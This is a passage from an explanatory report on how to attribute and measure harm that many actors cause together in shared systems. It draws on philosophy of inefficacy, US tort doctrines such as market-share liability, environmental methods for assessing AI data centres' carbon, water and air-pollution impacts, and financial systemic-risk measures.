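Whether anyone could notice a single contribution matters little for measurement. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) suggests that cases where no single contribution seems to make a difference always involve either many tiny effects or a few contributions that trigger large effects, and that the expected harm is much the same either way. If one more machine-written web page makes the web very slightly worse, an assessor can add up the pages' effects without deciding whether any one of them is noticeable.

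#### Budolfson's buffers and Nefsky's dilemma

A more damaging reply is that one purchase may be very unlikely to cross the threshold. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) describes a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so there is a threshold, as Kagan's argument requires. But a customer who knows Richard's sales record also knows that one more purchase has almost no chance of being number 18,001. The expected effect of buying a T-shirt is therefore close to zero, not one extra T-shirt. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain reliable buffers of this kind, including unsold stock and waste, and that even a small buffer can keep the expected effect close to zero if people can count on it.

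Nefsky adds a dilemma in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. Ms Lavish drives a large SUV for fun most Sundays, while Ms Green hardly ever drives but occasionally goes hiking by car. Suppose one trip by each produces the same emissions and the same enjoyment. If the expected harm of a trip is too small to outweigh the enjoyment, Lavish does nothing wrong all year. If it is large enough, Green's rare trip is wrong too. Neither verdict seems right. This is a problem for a theory of personal duty, but less of a problem for a charge on emissions, because Lavish would pay far more than Green for driving more.

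Whether Kagan or Budolfson is right about a given system depends largely on how close it is to capacity. Suppose a small firm wants to add 1 unit of load to the grid. It will overload the grid only if everyone else's load is exactly 100 units.

- If the others' load is equally likely to be any whole number from 91 to 110, the chance is 1 in 20 and the expected cost is $600,000.
- If the others' load reliably stays between 70 and 85, the expected cost is zero.
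- If the others' load is certain to exceed 100, the expected cost is also zero, because the grid will fail regardless.
- If the others' load is exactly 100, the expected cost is the full $12 million.

The argument therefore works when nobody can tell how close the next threshold is. The expected effect of one act equals the average effect of all of them, as in the butcher's shop, only if the harm also grows in steps, each about as large as the number of acts needed to reach it. The argument fails when people know there is a dependable buffer, or know that the damage will happen whatever they do. If they know the system is nearly full, one more user's expected harm is far larger than the average. Published figures for spare capacity would help settle these disputes more than further thought experiments would.

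Budolfson also applies the argument to household electricity and claims that turning off the lights has essentially no expected effect on the amount of power produced. This example looks weaker than the T-shirts, because an act can have a buffer against one harm but not against another. Switching off a lamp will almost certainly not decide whether anyone builds a power station, but grid operators have to match generation to demand from moment to moment, so lower demand generally means less generation.

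*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if other people are going to cause a harm no matter what, a lone refusal achieves nothing, and the fault lies with them. This applies to B when everyone knows that C is certain to connect. The troubling cases are those where every member of a group follows the same advice correctly and the result is still a disaster. B and C are in that position if each treats the other's connection as settled.

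One response is that B should stay out for the sake of fairness, or to avoid taking part in something harmful. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, doubts that such reasons are enough on their own. Pouring water into a cart for thirsty people counts as doing one's part in a rescue only if the water might help. Nefsky proposes that an act can make progress towards an outcome without deciding it. This seems to describe B's 10 units, which helped bring down the grid even though it would have failed without them.

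Kagan separately warns against using shares of a total to decide what to do. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Crediting each person with five lives would justify the fifth in joining the others instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die. Kagan is right about decisions, but this is no objection to using shares to divide a bill. The Shapley value can even be read as B's expected effect if B had an equal chance of joining at any point in the order. Before the event, B should use any better information it has instead of assuming equal chances. Afterwards, someone has to pay the $12 million, and if each company's share were based on the difference it made given what the others did, A would pay all of it.

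### How courts have coped

American courts have several ways around the but-for test, mostly designed for injured people who cannot prove which wrongdoer hurt them. One is not to divide responsibility among the wrongdoers. Chockler and Halpern describe the standard principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, which many states have limited, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer. If the courts found all three data centre companies at fault and A and B were bankrupt, C could owe $12 million. This protects victims, but the amount a small contributor owes depends on whether the others can pay.

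#### Market-share liability

The best-known attempt to divide responsibility for a harm among many contributors is the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Sindell developed a tumour and blamed the drug. But about 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years nobody could tell which company's product her mother had taken.

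The existing exceptions did not fit Sindell's case. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the plaintiff and one of them hit him, so the court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. But both possible culprits were in court in that case, while Sindell's appeal involved five companies out of about 200. The judges found no common plan among the manufacturers, since copying each other's methods was normal business practice. They also declined to hold the whole industry liable for its safety standards. A federal court had earlier suggested that approach for six makers of blasting caps, who had handed some safety work to their trade association, but had warned against extending it to large numbers of producers.

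So the court created a new rule. If a plaintiff sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the drug her mother might have taken, each must pay its market share of the damages unless it proves that it could not have made the drug her mother took. One company had already got out of the suit by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born. The court reasoned that over many such cases, each maker would pay for roughly the harm its own product had done.

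Three of the seven judges dissented. Justice Richardson objected that a company could have to pay even though it most likely had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury, and that nobody knew what "substantial" meant. Five years later the Supreme Court of California decided that a company with 10% of the market did not meet the standard.

Applying market-share liability to the grid means dividing the cost in proportion to load, which gives $5.1 million, $3.4 million and $3.4 million. The doctrine deals with a different problem, because only one company made the pills that Sindell's mother took, and market shares were used because nobody knew which one. On the grid, all three data centres drew power, and the meters show how much. Richardson's objection is much weaker here, because no company would pay for a harm it had no part in.

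An AI case under *Sindell* would need a plaintiff with an injury of their own, and harm to a shared system often doesn't injure anyone in particular. The defendants would have to be at fault and together hold a substantial share of the market, though the market share requirement may be easy to meet where a few providers dominate. The harder requirement is that the products be interchangeable. Every DES pill followed one formula, but two language models can differ greatly in how often they produce false or repetitive text, so a company's share of users may be a poor guide to its share of the harm. The doctrine would fit best where the outputs are similar and untraceable, as with near-identical machine-written applications that overload a public office.

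#### Public nuisance and standing

Public nuisance fits shared systems more closely. In American law it means an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as the right to use a road or a river. A state or city can sue to stop it without identifying an individual victim. A private person can usually sue only if they suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. Other people's contributions are not a complete defence, so B could not escape liability just by pointing to A and C.

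The hard part of a nuisance case is showing that the right is public and that the defendant interfered with it. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. A company that sells a cover-letter tool looks more like that drug maker than like a factory polluting a river, and courts are unlikely to recognise a public right to informative cover letters. A data centre that destabilises a grid is closer to the factory, but a nuisance case against it would still need evidence that its electricity demand was unreasonable and a way to divide the cost.

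Federal courts also require standing, which means a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own that is fairly traceable to the defendant and that a ruling could remedy. The US Supreme Court set out this test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), where environmental groups failed it. A bidder on Freelancer.com would probably fail it too, because they couldn't tie any rejected bid to the button.

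A small contribution to a harm does not rule out standing to sue. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, although those vehicles produce only a small part of the world's emissions. The court rejected the argument that a regulatory step cannot be challenged just because it is small. But it also gave weight to the fact that Massachusetts was a state and that it was losing its own coastline to the sea. In an AI case, the equivalent would be a plaintiff that owns or runs part of the damaged system. A grid operator with a $12 million repair bill would easily qualify, but the public web and the market for freelance work have no single owner who could sue over the damage.

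## What can be taken from the measurement of environmental damage?

Scientists can often estimate how much damage particular polluters do to shared systems such as the climate or a city's air, even though nobody owns them. Smuha proposes environmental law as a model for governing AI's societal harm, partly because it provides for independent public monitoring and lets people act without proving a loss of their own. Four methods from environmental science look useful for such monitoring. AI's own pollution is the natural place to try them, because carbon, water and nitrogen oxides are at least measured in agreed units.

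### Life-cycle assessment

Life-cycle assessment adds up what a product takes from the environment and releases into it, from raw materials to disposal. The assessor chooses a unit (one server, one prompt, one year of operation) and decides which stages to count. The assessor then lists the energy, water and materials for each stage and converts the list into impacts such as tonnes of CO2.

The method can be attributional or consequential. Suppose a data centre uses 100 GWh a year on a grid that emits an average of 400 kg of CO2 per MWh. An attributional assessment assigns the data centre its share of the grid's emissions, which is 100,000 MWh × 400 kg, or 40,000 tonnes. A consequential assessment estimates how much emissions rise because the data centre is there. If the power plants that raise their output to serve it emit 700 kg per MWh, the increase is 70,000 tonnes.

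Attributional figures add up to the grid's total, just as customers' shares of a bill add up to the whole when it is divided by load. Consequential figures compare the world with a baseline, as the but-for test does, and need not add up to the grid's total. If every customer on this grid reported emissions at 700 kg per MWh, together they would report far more than the grid emits.

In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) made an attributional estimate of the electricity use and carbon emissions of 403 of the very large data centres that serve cloud and AI companies. They matched each site to its grid region and assumed that every power plant there supplied it in proportion to the plant's output. The sites used 68–99 TWh in the year to April 2025, and generating that electricity emitted 37–54 million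 tonnes of CO2. Their electricity was about 48% more carbon-intensive than the national average, and about 90% of their demand came from grid regions above that average. Guidi and colleagues say that choosing a site for a new data centre requires a consequential method instead.

The consequential estimate also depends on the time horizon. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) distinguishes the plant that responds to extra demand this hour from the plants companies build over the following years because demand has grown. In its worked example, the same workload emits 10.8 tonnes of CO2 a day if a gas plant responds and 2.16 tonnes if the extra supply is mostly renewable.

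Water accounts are even more sensitive to such choices. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) shows this with hydropower, whose reservoirs lose water to evaporation. An analyst who assigns all of that evaporation to electricity gets 84 litres per kWh. An analyst who subtracts the evaporation that occurred before the dam existed (the baseline) and splits the rest equally among the reservoir's uses (attribution) gets 4.32 litres. Masanet finds that estimates of US data centres' water use can differ about 24-fold across combinations of choices made in published studies.

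Life-cycle assessment needs each site's electricity and water use, the emissions of the power plants that supply it, and an inventory of its hardware. AI companies disclose little of this. Guidi and colleagues had to infer electricity use from each building's electrical capacity and an assumed load, and they could not separate AI from other computing. Accounts of operating emissions largely omit hardware manufacturing, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) is an exception because it follows Google's machines from manufacture to disposal.

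### Cumulative effects and critical loads

Unlike the warming from a tonne of CO2, the harm from using a litre of water depends on where it happens. Cumulative effects assessment therefore starts with the affected system, such as a river, a body of air or a water utility. The assessor estimates how much load the system can bear and compares that with the total of all existing and foreseeable loads on it. One such limit is the critical load, which is the most pollution an ecosystem is thought to be able to take without significant damage. European governments used critical loads in the 1990s to decide how far each country should cut the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain.

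Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, apply the same reasoning to water utilities. Their index divides the water a data centre evaporates on its peak day by the most the local utility can deliver in a day:

burden = (average daily withdrawal ÷ utility capacity) × share evaporated × (peak day ÷ average day)

Meta's site in Lebanon, Indiana, withdraws an average of 4.81 million litres of water a day, of which about 77% evaporates. Its peak day is 6.3 times the average, and the utility can deliver 17.4 million litres a day. The site's burden, measured as peak-day evaporation divided by the utility's capacity, is therefore (4.81 ÷ 17.4) × 0.77 × 6.3 = 1.34, or 134%. The burden of Google's site in Henderson, Nevada, is only 0.2%, because a huge regional system supplies the town.

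The 134% figure for Lebanon can't describe a day that has happened, because no utility can deliver more than its capacity. The inputs imply a peak withdrawal of 30.3 million litres, the amount the site is due to receive by 2031, after the city has expanded its water system. Measured against the planned new supply, the burden is 25%. The 134% is better evidence that the city had to expand its system than that it ran out of water. For six of the ten sites in the study, the ratio of peak day to average day is a default value, not a measurement.

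Peak water demand matters more than the annual total because pipes and treatment plants must have enough capacity for the day of highest demand. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, project that US data centres will account for only 0.6–1.1% of annual withdrawals from public water systems in 2030 if they use water as intensively as in 2024. But data centres draw the most water on the hottest days, and by 2030 they would need 697–1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity. New York City's average daily supply, for comparison, is about 1,000 million gallons.

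An index for one facility can't detect a cumulative burden. To detect one, Akinade and colleagues use research that compares withdrawals with the river water available in a drought. A withdrawal of 14 million litres a day is 0.05% of the water available from the Missouri, but 104% of that available from Arizona's Salt River. In Phoenix, cumulative demand has already reached 103% of the sustainable limit, yet each project is assessed separately for its permit. The five AI providers that each add 3% to a system with 10% spare capacity pose the same problem.

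The limit has to be based on what the system itself can bear. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) classes a river basin as carrying a high burden if its data centres use more water than those in the median basin that hosts any. This helps to rank basins, but half of them would still be above the line if water use fell to a tenth everywhere. The study calls a basin a hotspot only if there is also high water stress in or next to it. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) weights each litre by how much water the area has left after demand, which comes closer to a critical load.

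An assessment that covers only water would miss the electricity demand that saving water can add. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) argues that AI need not add much to the world's water use, because newer equipment tolerates warmer coolant, which outside air can cool without evaporation. Masanet estimates that this works on days of up to 40°C if the coolant can be as warm as 45°C. With older designs, dry cooling increases demand on the power grid. Han and colleagues report that evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25–35% during summer peaks at one company's planned campuses in Louisiana.

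Utilities generally know their own capacity, but the loads to compare it with are harder to find because data centre operators rarely disclose their peak water use.

### Extreme event attribution

A particular heatwave could have happened without climate change, so the but-for test rarely gives a clear answer. Extreme event attribution compares probabilities instead. Scientists define the event, for example as three days above a certain temperature in one region. They estimate its yearly probability in today's climate (p1) and use climate models to estimate its yearly probability in a world without human emissions (p0). The fraction of attributable risk is 1 − p0/p1.

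If warming has raised the chance of a given kind of heatwave from 1% to 4%, the fraction of the risk attributable to warming is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. Over a long period, three out of four such heatwaves would not have happened without the warming. This doesn't mean that warming supplied three quarters of the heat, and nobody can tell which of the four would have happened anyway. In an early use of this method, climate scientists concluded that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a European summer as hot as 2003's.

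Modellers extend the method to one emitter by removing that emitter's emissions and running the calculation again. If the chance of extreme heat falls from 4% to 3.9%, the emitter accounts for 0.1/4, or 2.5%, of the present risk. Shares calculated this way may not add up to 0.75, because the chance of extreme heat does not rise in proportion to emissions. Averaging each emitter's share over every order of removal, as the Shapley value does, would make the shares add up to 0.75.

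AI's contribution to climate change would be tiny. Guidi and colleagues' central estimate of 45 million tonnes is about 0.1% of the world's yearly CO2 emissions from fossil fuels, and today's warming comes from emissions since the nineteenth century. Researchers could use a model to calculate AI's effect on a heatwave, but they couldn't confirm the result by observation.

In August 2025, gas turbines began arriving in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to the AI company SpaceXAI. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide to measure the effect on local air pollution. They compared readings for April to July 2026 with readings for the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. To remove regional changes, they took the level within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted the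 level 10–20 km away. This difference rose by an amount equal to about 49% of the area's earlier average. The increase was the most anomalous at any of 656 US urban locations in any year since 2020.

After finding that pollution had increased, the researchers ran further tests to identify the source. The pollution grew as more turbines arrived, spread downwind from the site, and built up when the wind was weak, which is typical of a nearby source. Two neighbouring power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to explain the increase. The researchers applied the same method to a large data centre under construction in Louisiana and found no increase, which suggests that building work was not the cause.

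Qiang and colleagues made the same comparison between a world with the cause and a world without it, but they could measure their baseline instead of simulating it. They also didn't need the company's cooperation. The company does not publish hourly emissions for the turbines, and the nearest recently active government monitor for nitrogen dioxide was 25 km away.

### Damage functions

A damage function turns physical change into money. For air pollution, it works in steps:

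1. An atmospheric model converts emissions into concentrations of fine particles in each area.
2. Population data show how many people breathe them.
3. Studies of past deaths supply the extra risk of dying per unit of exposure.
4. The value of a statistical life converts the expected deaths into dollars.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or from the extra wages they accept for small increases. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

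Qiang and colleagues ran an inventory of the Southaven turbines' emissions through such a model. They estimate 4.4 premature deaths a year, worth $49 million, with 82% of the deaths outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines. The estimate rises to 8.5 deaths when it is based on a more recent study of how mortality responds to pollution. Neither figure includes childhood asthma or the turbines' contribution to ozone.

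The baseline matters here too, because the 4.4 deaths are relative to having no turbines. Per unit of electricity, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much damage as those from grid power. But the two sources do about equal damage in the researchers' main model when it also counts sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, which come largely from coal plants. The turbines therefore did more harm than not running the data centre would have, but perhaps no more than powering it from the grid. Fitting all the turbines with the exhaust treatment that some already have would make them cleaner than the grid.

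Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, applied damage functions to about 2,800 US data centres. The electricity they used in 2025 caused an estimated $24.6 billion of damage, $20 billion from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from air pollution. These figures are attributional because Muller used each region's average emissions. AI's share is about $3.7 billion, but this depends on an outside estimate that AI accounts for 15% of data centres' energy use. Cryptocurrency mining caused a quarter of the total damage.

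The total depends heavily on the price assigned to carbon. Muller's main estimate values the damage from a tonne of CO2 at about $190. At about $50, an earlier official figure, the total falls to $9.9 billion for the same emissions. The two prices differ because of disputes about how bad warming will be and how much weight to give people who are not yet born. Similar totals can also cover different kinds of harm. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024) projects that US data centres could cause more than $20 billion in health costs in 2028 if they grow fast, including about 1,300 deaths. That looks close to Muller's figure, but it includes only health costs, whereas 80% of Muller's total is climate damage.

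Whether a remedy seems worthwhile can depend on whose losses are counted and over how many years. Qiang and colleagues compared the cost of exhaust treatment on a new turbine with the health damage it avoids. Over 30 years, the benefits are about 1.5 times the cost, but over one year at a single site they are only 0.18 times the cost. If Mississippi counts only its own residents, the benefits are less than 0.3 times the cost even over 30 years. These ratios discount future benefits at 7% a year. At 3%, the 30-year ratio of 1.5 rises above 2. None of these choices is a scientific finding, so an assessor should publish the deaths and tonnes of pollution alongside the dollar figures and let readers apply their own dollar values.

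Damage functions require everything the other methods measure, plus response rates and prices. For air pollution, decades of public health research supply the response rates, and AI adds no new difficulty. The weakest input is again the estimate of how much electricity AI uses and where.

### Can a tiny prompt and a large burden both be right?

AI developers prefer to report the footprint of a single prompt. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account and also includes other companies' figures.

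| Company and unit | Reported footprint | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Google, median text prompt to Gemini | 0.24 Wh, 0.03 g CO2e, 0.26 mL water | AI chips, host computers, idle machines and cooling, but not training, outside networks or users' devices |
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT prompt | 0.34 Wh, 0.3 mL water | Not stated |
| Mistral AI, response of 400 tokens (about 300 words) | 1.14 g CO2e, 45 mL water | Life-cycle assessment |

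Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's. Some of the gap must come from differences in models and response lengths, but much of it probably comes from what each figure counts. Google counts only water that evaporates in cooling its data centres, while a life-cycle assessment can include water used at power plants and chip factories. Google also takes credit in its carbon figure for the clean electricity it buys, which lowers its reported emissions from 345 to 94 g per kWh. Without that credit, the figure for the prompt would be about 0.09 g instead of 0.03 g.

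Google's median prompt uses only 0.24 Wh, less than a television uses in nine seconds. A billion of these prompts a day would use 88 GWh a year, against roughly 250,000 GWh for all US data centres. They would evaporate 260,000 litres of water a day, while Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, evaporates about 10.5 million, forty times as much. These figures don't support the usual explanation that prompts can strain a region because there are billions of them.

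Most of the burden comes from work that the per-prompt figure leaves out. The same data centres train models, make videos and run other companies' software. The figure is also a median, so a few very heavy prompts barely change it. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one uses 100 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh but the average is 1.24 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. It describes a typical prompt well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would underestimate the total. AI agents add to the underestimate because they call a model repeatedly to finish one task.

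Place and timing account for more of the difference. Google's water figure relies on a yearly average across its data centres, but the utility in Council Bluffs has to supply one campus on the hottest day of the year.

Total energy use can rise even as each prompt uses less. Google cut the energy for its median prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025, but Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that data centres will use 11.8% of the country's electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5–15.3%. The effect of that growth on electricity prices and blackouts is a separate question from pollution. A town deciding whether to approve a data centre can't rely on Google's per-prompt figure, though someone wondering whether to feel guilty about asking a chatbot a question can.

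### Where the analogy weakens

Methods for measuring environmental damage work because a tonne of a pollutant from one chimney can be added to a tonne from another. Information and markets have no such agreed unit. A false news story, a thousand near-identical web pages and a volunteer who stops answering questions may all damage what the public can find out, but there is no standard way to add them together. Even litres of water need to be weighted before a total means much, and those weights are based on measured flows and demand. To measure damage to trust in the news, an assessor would have to invent both the unit and the weights.

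Baselines are a bigger obstacle. Qiang and colleagues could compare against two earlier years of readings, a ring of clean air around the turbines and 655 other urban locations. There is no web untouched by language models to compare ours with. Archived pages from before ChatGPT show what the web was like, but not what it would have become by now. A less affected website or language could act as a comparison, but text and people move between websites much more freely than nitrogen dioxide moves between cities. On Freelancer.com, the button's effect was still mixed up with GPT-4's, even though the button had a sharp launch date.

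People also change their behavior in response to damage, which gases don't do. Employers who stopped trusting cover letters turned to reputation scores, and this changed how much harm each additional machine-written letter could do. A damage function estimated before such a change may be wrong afterward.

Cumulative effects assessment seems to transfer best to AI harms, because it needs a capacity and a total load but no universal unit. A public office can count the applications it receives and the number it can process, whoever wrote them. The consequential question also applies, and economists already have counterparts to the climate modeller's world without emissions, such as Galdin and Silbert's simulated job market. But climate models rest on physics, and scientists can test them against more than a century of weather records, whereas a model of a job market rests on assumptions about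 how people behave.

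## What can be taken from the measurement of financial systemic risk?

Financial regulators measure a system whose members react to one another, and environmental methods are weakest on systems of this kind. In finance, unlike in the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" means the risk that the whole system fails.

Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank had enough capital for its own risks. Capital is the shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Lehman Brothers reported a capital ratio of about 11% days before it went bankrupt, well above the required minimum.

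A small example shows what such checks miss. Two banks each have capital worth 10% of their assets. One lends only to farmers and the other only to shops. Each year, each kind of loan has an independent 10% chance of losing 15% of its value. Each bank therefore has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and there is a 1% chance that both fail. If the banks swap half their loans, a slump in one sector costs each bank only 7.5% of its assets, so they fail only when both sectors slump in the same year. Each bank's chance of failing drops to 1%, but the chance that both fail is still 1%, so whenever one fails, the other does too.

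A supervisor who examined either bank alone would see a tenfold improvement. Wagner (2010) showed in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* that diversification can even make joint failure more likely. After 2008, economists developed measures of how banks fail together.

### Three measures based on share prices

Marginal expected shortfall (MES) is the average percentage fall in a firm's share price on the market's worst days, usually the worst 5%. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) derive it in *Measuring Systemic Risk*. The system's return is the weighted sum of the firms' returns, so its average loss on those days is the weighted sum of the firms' average losses:

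system's expected shortfall = sum of (firm's weight × firm's MES)

Suppose two banks each make up half the market, and on the market's worst days one falls by 6% and the other by 2%. The market then falls by 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 2% = 4%. The measure is "marginal" because it gives the rate at which the system's expected loss rises as a firm's weight increases. Like Shapley shares, the firms' weighted losses add up to the system's total loss.

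Delta-CoVaR reverses the question and asks how bad things get for the system when one firm is in trouble. It builds on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm exceeds only with some small probability, such as 1%. CoVaR is the system's value at risk given the state of one firm. In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016) subtract its value when the firm is at its median from its value when the firm is in distress:

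delta-CoVaR = CoVaR (firm at its VaR) − CoVaR (firm at its median)

Quantile regression estimates CoVaR by fitting a line to the bad outcomes instead of the average ones. Suppose the line puts the system's 1-in-100 loss at 3% plus half the firm's own loss. If the firm loses nothing at its median and 8% in distress, the system's 1-in-100 loss rises from 3% to 7%, and delta-CoVaR is the difference, 4 percentage points. The same shock may have hit both the firm and the system, so delta-CoVaR doesn't prove that the firm caused the extra loss.

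SRISK estimates how much capital a firm would lack in a crisis. Brownlees and Engle (2017) developed it in *SRISK*. Let D be the firm's debt, W the market value of its shares, and k the fraction of its assets that it should hold as capital. Its assets are worth D + W, so its shortfall today is k(D + W) − W. In a crisis, its shares lose a fraction called the long-run marginal expected shortfall (LRMES), often defined for a 40% fall in the market over six months. The formula assumes that the debt stays the same and replaces W with W(1 − LRMES), which gives:

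SRISK = kD − (1 − k)W(1 − LRMES)

A bank with $90 billion of debt and shares worth $10 billion has assets of $100 billion. If k is 8%, it needs $8 billion of capital, so it looks sound today. If its LRMES is 50%, its SRISK is 0.08 × 90 − 0.92 × 10 × 0.5 = 7.2 − 4.6, or $2.6 billion. This is the capital it would lack in the crisis, when its shares would be worth $5 billion and its assets $95 billion, so it would need $7.6 billion of capital and have only $5 billion.

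### Contagion models and system-wide stress tests

Share prices can show that two banks fall together but not why, whereas network models trace losses along actual debts. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) assumes that every bank pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise divides everything it has among its creditors. A computer recalculates the payments until they are consistent with one another.

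Suppose bank A owes B $10 million, B owes C $8 million, and C owes its depositors $9 million. Bad loans leave A with only $4 million, which it pays to B. B has $1 million of its own, so it can pay C just $5 million and defaults even though it made no bad loans itself. C has $5 million of its own, so it ends up with $10 million and survives, but its cushion has shrunk from $4 million to $1 million.

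Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, find that many connections between banks help a financial system absorb small shocks but spread large ones. Upper (2011) reviewed interbank simulations and concluded that chains of default are unlikely but could be very costly. Banks can also hurt one another when neither owes the other money. A bank that sells assets to raise cash lowers their price, which weakens every other holder and may force more sales.

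An ordinary stress test applies the same imagined recession to each bank and calculates its losses, largely leaving out how firms would react. The Bank of England's first system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms what they would do in a market shock. The Bank then checked whether their plans were compatible. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend, which no single firm's answers could have revealed. A second exercise, on private markets, was under way in July 2026.

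### How well did the measures work?

There is better evidence that these measures can rank firms by systemic risk than that they can predict crises. Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK placed Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, Morgan Stanley, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac among the largest contributors to systemic risk as early as the first quarter of 2005. Adrian and Brunnermeier's forward-looking version of delta-CoVaR, calculated for the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the variation in delta-CoVaR during the financial crisis.

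These tests use the crisis that prompted economists to invent the measures. *Back to the Future* (2020), by Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues, applied CoVaR and SRISK to eight New York banking panics before 1933. Both measures helped identify systemically important banks up to six months ahead, but were only somewhat effective at predicting when a panic would come.

Simpler figures may work as well as specialized measures of systemic risk. Idier, Lamé and Mésonnier (2014) studied 65 large US banks and found that standard balance-sheet ratios predicted losses in the 2008 crisis better than marginal expected shortfall (MES). Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2013) found that different systemic risk measures picked out different firms, and that their rankings mostly resembled a ranking by ordinary market risk or by total liabilities.

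Relying on share prices is a serious weakness, because they are usually high and stable before a crash. If optimism doubled the example bank's share value to $20 billion, its SRISK would go from a $2.6 billion shortfall to a $2 billion surplus, even though its loans and debts hadn't changed. Hope of a government rescue can also keep prices high. The estimates are also based on few crises. The worst 5% of a year's trading days is only about 13 days, most of them not comparable to 2008, so LRMES is largely an extrapolation.

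Stress tests don't depend on market prices, but they can fail in other ways. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. When international regulators decided which banks must hold extra capital, they used none of the three price-based measures and instead scored banks on size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. This scoring method is easier to copy for AI than the price-based measures, since an AI model has no share price.

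### What regulators measure about AI

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed indicators of this kind in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report covers several dangers, three of which matter most for shared failure.

| Concern | Examples of proposed indicators |
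|---|---|
| Supplier concentration | Critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected ones; providers' market shares in models, chips, cloud computing and data |
| Substitutability | Cost and performance of rival services; time and cost of switching; number of competitive providers |
| Market correlation | Institutions using each popular model or data source; statistical links between AI use and price swings; autonomy of AI in key markets |

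The best public figures on concentration come from a UK survey of financial firms. In 2024, the three most-used model providers made up 44% of the providers firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses, up from 17%. But firms rated only about 16% of those outsourced uses as highly material, so dependence was growing faster than it was becoming critical. Readers can check whether that still holds in the next survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

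Market correlation is much harder to measure. The FSB says that direct indicators, such as stress-test results or a measure of how AI models interact, "are not currently available", so everything in the table's last row is a proxy. The FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected AI monitoring data every year, none did so more often, and only a few collected any data on correlation. Even simple counts can mislead, because when firms modify a model they bought, some call it "third-party" and others call it "internally developed".

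In June 2026 the FSB opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. These practices are meant to guide responsible use and do not by themselves provide the missing measurements.

The Bank of England set out its own framework in April 2025, with four routes from AI to financial instability:

- banks' and insurers' core decisions
- trading in financial markets
- reliance on AI service providers
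- cyberattacks from outside

The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 treats cyberattacks as the most immediate concern. In one of its three scenarios, large firms defend themselves well but a fault at a shared supplier still disrupts many institutions at once. Trading looked less urgent because the evidence suggested that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and rarely to trade unsupervised. The Bank thinks this could change if AI starts to outperform older models in tests. Its November 2026 report adds that AI is deepening connections between institutions through common technologies and providers.

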